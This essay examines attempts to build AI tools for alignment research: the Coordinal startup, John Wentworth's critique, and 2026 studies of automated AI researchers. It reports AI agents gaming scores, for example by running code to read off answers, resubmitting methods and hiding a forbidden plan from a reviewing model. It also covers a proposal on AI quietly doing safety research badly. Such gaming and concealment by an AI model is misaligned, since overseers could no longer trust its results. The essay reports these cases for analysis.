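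Thibodeau was also torn. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, he hoped that a company could bring new money into AI safety but worried about the incentives that come with automating research. One commenter approved of almost all startups except a small group, including those that speed up AI-driven research and development. Coordinal's work came very close to this. Later in 2025 the founders chose a for-profit company, and Mehta turned the donations, by then $125,062, into an investment that could pay the donors back if someone bought the company.

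Thibodeau wrote a separate proposal about the risk that an AI system doing safety research might secretly do it badly, and that people could rely on the flawed result when they build the next system. He didn't consider this a real worry with the models of 2025, but he argued that developers need a safety case before anyone hands such work to more capable models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is low enough. He planned a set of test tasks called SafetyResearchBench and experiments on whether longer reasoning helps a model hide poor work more than it helps a monitor detect it. The study would have taken 18 months, whereas Coordinal hoped its scaffold would be solving open safety questions within three months.

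### What remained in 2026

After Thibodeau left in October 2025, Mehta kept improving the scaffold. He tested it on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. In about a month, with about $30,000 of computing, he raised the average score from 0.55 to 1.62 without changing the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4. Only three of the seven tasks scored well above the reference, so a few high scores must have raised the average. The result still supports Thibodeau's view that good scaffolding can greatly improve an existing model's performance, although newer models soon matched the result. RE-Bench tests engineering skill, so the result doesn't show that the scaffold could answer an open question about alignment.

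Mehta also put a version online where users could paste in a research plan. A friend who tried it in February 2026 couldn't work out the interface. In April the grantmaker Coefficient Giving turned down his $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and Coordinal is now dormant. The founders had foreseen a shortage of computing power and slow adoption, but not that they would split up or that one person would have to run the organization, the research and the cloud servers. Coordinal doesn't appear to have published SafetyResearchBench or any safety findings from its scaffold.

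Thibodeau has moved toward protecting society from powerful AI. In May 2026 he was exploring a startup to harden critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and looking for people who know about energy and security. He had once worked at Canada's energy regulator. He was also building a system to make formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, practical on a large scale. He hoped the system would reduce both misuse of AI and the risk of losing control of it.

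## Do the objections hold, and what does the evidence of 2026 add?

In early 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, published the most direct criticism of plans like Thibodeau's. He thought most people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment research had hardly worked on the hard parts of alignment and usually turned to tool building to avoid them. He didn't object to the tools themselves, and thought ones comparable to Google search, a weak "cognitive tool", could help alignment research a good deal.

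### Tools for the wrong problem

Wentworth compared these builders to founders who want to sell a product to laboratory biologists but have never worked in a laboratory. He guessed that inexperience would make the founders about 10 times less likely to build something really useful, even if they interviewed and observed plenty of biologists. Without that research, he guessed, they would be another 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed. If he was right, the 2022 survey was sensible but could not make up for a lack of experience.

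Wentworth then imagined some products and their builders. The builder who understands research least offers a language model that produces random ideas, which researchers already have plenty of. A somewhat better-informed builder offers a programming environment. Wentworth would try it, but coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months.

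A theorem prover comes closer to Wentworth's needs, but most of his work is finding a good "operationalization", a mathematical definition or measurement that captures a vague idea. A researcher who wants to prove that an AI system will never deceive its users, for example, first has to define deception. She can use the prover to learn that the theorem doesn't follow from her definition, but not to learn how close she is to a better one. The best-informed builder therefore trains a model on examples of good definitions. Wentworth sees from the examples that whoever collected them couldn't tell a robust definition from an improvised one.

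Parts of Thibodeau's program resemble these products. The 2022 team wanted a brainstorming aid, and the later assistant was meant to run inside a code editor. The simulated reviewer, with its training data from machine-learning conferences, risked having the same fault as the collection of definitions.

Wentworth advised tool builders to work on the alignment problem itself until they had made some progress. They could also find a co-founder with that experience, although he thought only a few dozen such people existed. Then they should build for one person or a handful. He would first try building a tool that displays what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a concrete example for testing each step of a proof.

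Thibodeau replied in March 2023 that he mostly agreed. He had spent six months away from tool building, doing research at MATS, and doubted that this was long enough. He planned to alternate between research and tool building, starting with his own bottlenecks so that every tool had at least one user. He also planned to imagine how someone might eventually solve alignment and work backward to the tools that would have helped.

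This was a reasonable but partial answer to the charge of inexperience. A builder with six months of research experience knows a beginner's bottlenecks, but the people Wentworth most wanted to help have different ones, which are harder to describe in an interview.

Another reader thought Wentworth had overstated the penalty for inexperience, and guessed that it makes success 30 to 80 percent less likely, rather than 90 percent or more. This reader listed products that had sped up research, such as coding assistants, spreadsheets and Google Scholar. Nearly all were general tools, whose makers can't have been experts in every field that uses them. But the list was also evidence against large gains, since the reader credited mathematical software and Google Scholar with perhaps 1.3 to 2 times the output, and could think of no single product that had tripled it. The reader's test for a tripling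 was whether you would give up the tool in exchange for working nine hours a day instead of three. The reader admitted listing only the examples that came to mind.

### How much faster could one researcher work?

Wentworth also thought that even a well-made tool would be limited by the user's own speed if the important thinking still had to pass through the user. Counting only the steps that hold up progress on the hard problems, he found a doubling of output plausible and a 5 to 10 times increase optimistic. Thibodeau was aiming for at least a 10 times increase or, failing that, a few specific breakthroughs. He hadn't decided when he would give up on the approach.

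Neither of them published a calculation, but the 2022 survey allows a rough one. When a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, rather than removing it, the speed-up formula becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The respondent who spent half their time programming would work about 1.8 times as fast overall, or 1/(0.5 + 0.05), if programming became ten times as fast. Instant programming would raise this to exactly 2, the figure Wentworth considers plausible. The respondent also spent 20 percent of their time reading, and if that became ten times as fast too, the total would rise to 2.7. If everything except the 15 percent spent developing ideas took no time, it would reach 6.7. A tenfold overall speedup would therefore require AI to do some of the work of developing ideas.

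A researcher like Wentworth would gain much less from faster programming. Someone who spends six working weeks choosing an experiment and two days coding it would save about 6 percent of the total time if the coding were instant.

The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way, but they might not. A researcher who can run fifty experiments in a day has less reason to spend a month choosing one. A tool that leads someone to drop a worthless project could also be worth more than any time saved. The formula limits the gain from saving time within an unchanged routine, but it doesn't rule out a larger gain from a different routine, such as trying hundreds of ideas and keeping whatever works.

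### Secrecy and clutter

The 2022 team considered dual use a central danger, because tools that speed up alignment research may also speed up work on more capable AI. The team thought others would quite likely repurpose its tools if it published them with flashy demonstrations. It therefore released the dataset but planned to keep most of the rest within the alignment community and not to publish its methods. In 2024 Thibodeau asked people who wanted to help with the assistant to describe their background, and warned that he might turn some away.

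Secrecy protects only what is special about a tool. A set of prompts about alignment is of little use to a company training a larger model, and such a company already has coding agents. But secrecy does definite harm, because fewer people try the tools and outsiders can't judge whether they work.

One of Wentworth's readers suggested worrying less about tools for abstract research. To this reader, an AI that proves theorems seemed fairly safe, while one that thinks about network designs or better planning could easily help build a more capable system. The suggestion fits awkwardly with Wentworth's argument, because abstract research is also where he found it hardest to say what a useful tool would look like.

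In a later debate about AI collaborators for safety researchers, a critic pointed out that people who plan data centers would want one too. The proposal's defender answered that training on feedback from safety researchers would mainly improve the model's help with safety research, but conceded that teaching it to work with proof software would be a more general advance.

Some of the survey's respondents worried that if a writing assistant made posts easier to produce, people might publish more half-digested thoughts, and readers would find it harder to pick out the good ones. One respondent feared that good ideas from newcomers would suffer most. The team reported these comments without proposing a remedy. The search and summary tools it planned would have helped readers find relevant posts, but a summary doesn't show whether an argument is sound.

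### AI researchers with a score to raise

Wentworth's ceiling applies when a person does the thinking. In 2026 several teams handed over most of the thinking and measured the result.

In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train AI smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two that the training closes:

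(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could reach 80 percent, then training that brings the strong model to 75 percent gives a score of 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The nine copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding. It brought no statistically significant improvement when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

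The copies also tried to game the score. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, one copy found that it could run the code and read off the answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem that suits automation unusually well, and warned against treating the models as general-purpose alignment scientists.

In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, addressed ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Jan Hendrik Kirchner was also the first author of the 2022 dataset paper. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jan Kirchner*, Kirchner now works at Anthropic.

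For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model out of the behavior. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score combined three to five tests, and an agent could not do well by improving on only one. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

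The best methods closed between 26 percent of the distance to a perfect score, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers got one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest and note that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

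They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This result is harder to dismiss because the agents could revise the human ideas as much as they liked. Human research may still have helped them, since every run began with a survey of published work and the agents mostly stayed close to it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper.

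The speed-up formula leaves out changes in how researchers work, and this experiment is the closest example so far of such a change. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so trying many ideas was cheaper than choosing good ones. The experiment also produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could check by rerunning them, which is the kind of flood the survey respondents had feared. Each agent had to write a short paper before it saw its result, and another model compared the paper with the code. Most of the filtering was by score, however, and machine-written arguments on an alignment forum would have no scores to rank them by.

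The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few involved trying to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing model.

### Choosing the next experiment

Wentworth's complaint about coding tools was that choosing an experiment takes much longer than running it. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of the skill of choosing experiments. Its eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code.

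Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and kept the best attempt. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours on a chip and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

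The models were still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human competitors first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, or in any of the human submissions.

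These results suggest that AI can now help with the step that took Wentworth weeks or months, at least once someone has picked the problem and a way to measure success. They also strengthen the dual-use worry, because the same skill helps a company train a more capable model, and most of the tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn describe are ordinary AI development.

### What is left for special tools?

By 2024, a general model already seemed able to build some of the hackathon's projects from a single prompt. The experiments of 2026 suggest that special software around a strong model often adds little. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 design and code its own experiments in a standard coding tool, it scored 0.80 at about half the cost of their more elaborate setup, which scored 0.84. They had built that setup to separate two skills, not to raise output, so a purpose-built research tool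 might do better.

They also tried a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. It raised efficiency by an estimated 38 percent, though the uncertainty range included no gain. At the recent pace of progress, a new model would bring the same improvement in 1.4 months, so a small team that spends half a year on a scaffold could easily find that new models have already matched its gains. Anthropic even found that prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps badly hurt its agents' progress.

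Some parts of Thibodeau's plan hold up better. In the August study, removing the survey of earlier work cut the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing the forum where they shared results cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the effect could be partly chance. Still, the results fit the belief, early in the program, that organizing the literature and keeping a shared record of work would be valuable preparation. In the study, though, four AI agents compiled the literature survey themselves.

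### Research without a score

A 2025 essay on automating alignment research by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps clarify what these experiments do and don't answer. Carlsmith separates work by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a test score. Empirical alignment research is broader and resembles ordinary science. People also have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include finding clearer definitions, identifying threats from future systems and making an overall case that a system is safe.

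In the April and August studies, and in most of *TasteVal*, the task was to raise a number. Somebody else had already turned a vague worry into something measurable, which Wentworth called the main work. Chen and colleagues chose and validated tests for deception before any agent began. Expert judgment therefore still mattered, but for the test rather than for the first idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to Wentworth's problem when they hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. The models had to guess what counted as success, and usually built their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts used for comparison had known the scoring method. Still, a drop of about half is roughly what one would expect if defining success is a large part of the work.

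Research also requires choosing worthwhile projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the confident judgments of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, they estimated that another researcher would agree with those judgments 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost no model did clearly better than guessing. The proposals were for empirical work, which is easier to judge, and nobody carried out the projects to see which choice was right. The researchers had trouble too, with an estimated agreement of 53 percent before they discussed the proposals with each other.

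Wentworth's central concern is still largely untested. He wanted help with problems that nobody can yet define well, and with methods that will still work on AI much stronger than today's. Improving a small model's score on a deception test is useful, but it is progress on the kind of problem he set aside, where people can see what is wrong and keep trying fixes.

How much this matters depends on what alignment needs, which is disputed. Carlsmith expects conceptual advances to be important on the way to safe superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build, mainly through the current kind of empirical work, an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers. Such AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check research that is hard to judge, and better checking would make it safer to give them conceptual questions. Anthropic had a similar hope for its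 April study, because a good weak-to-strong method might help train AIs to do research tasks that have no clear score. But the study's best method made no measurable difference to a production model, and Carlsmith calls it an open question how far such checking can go.
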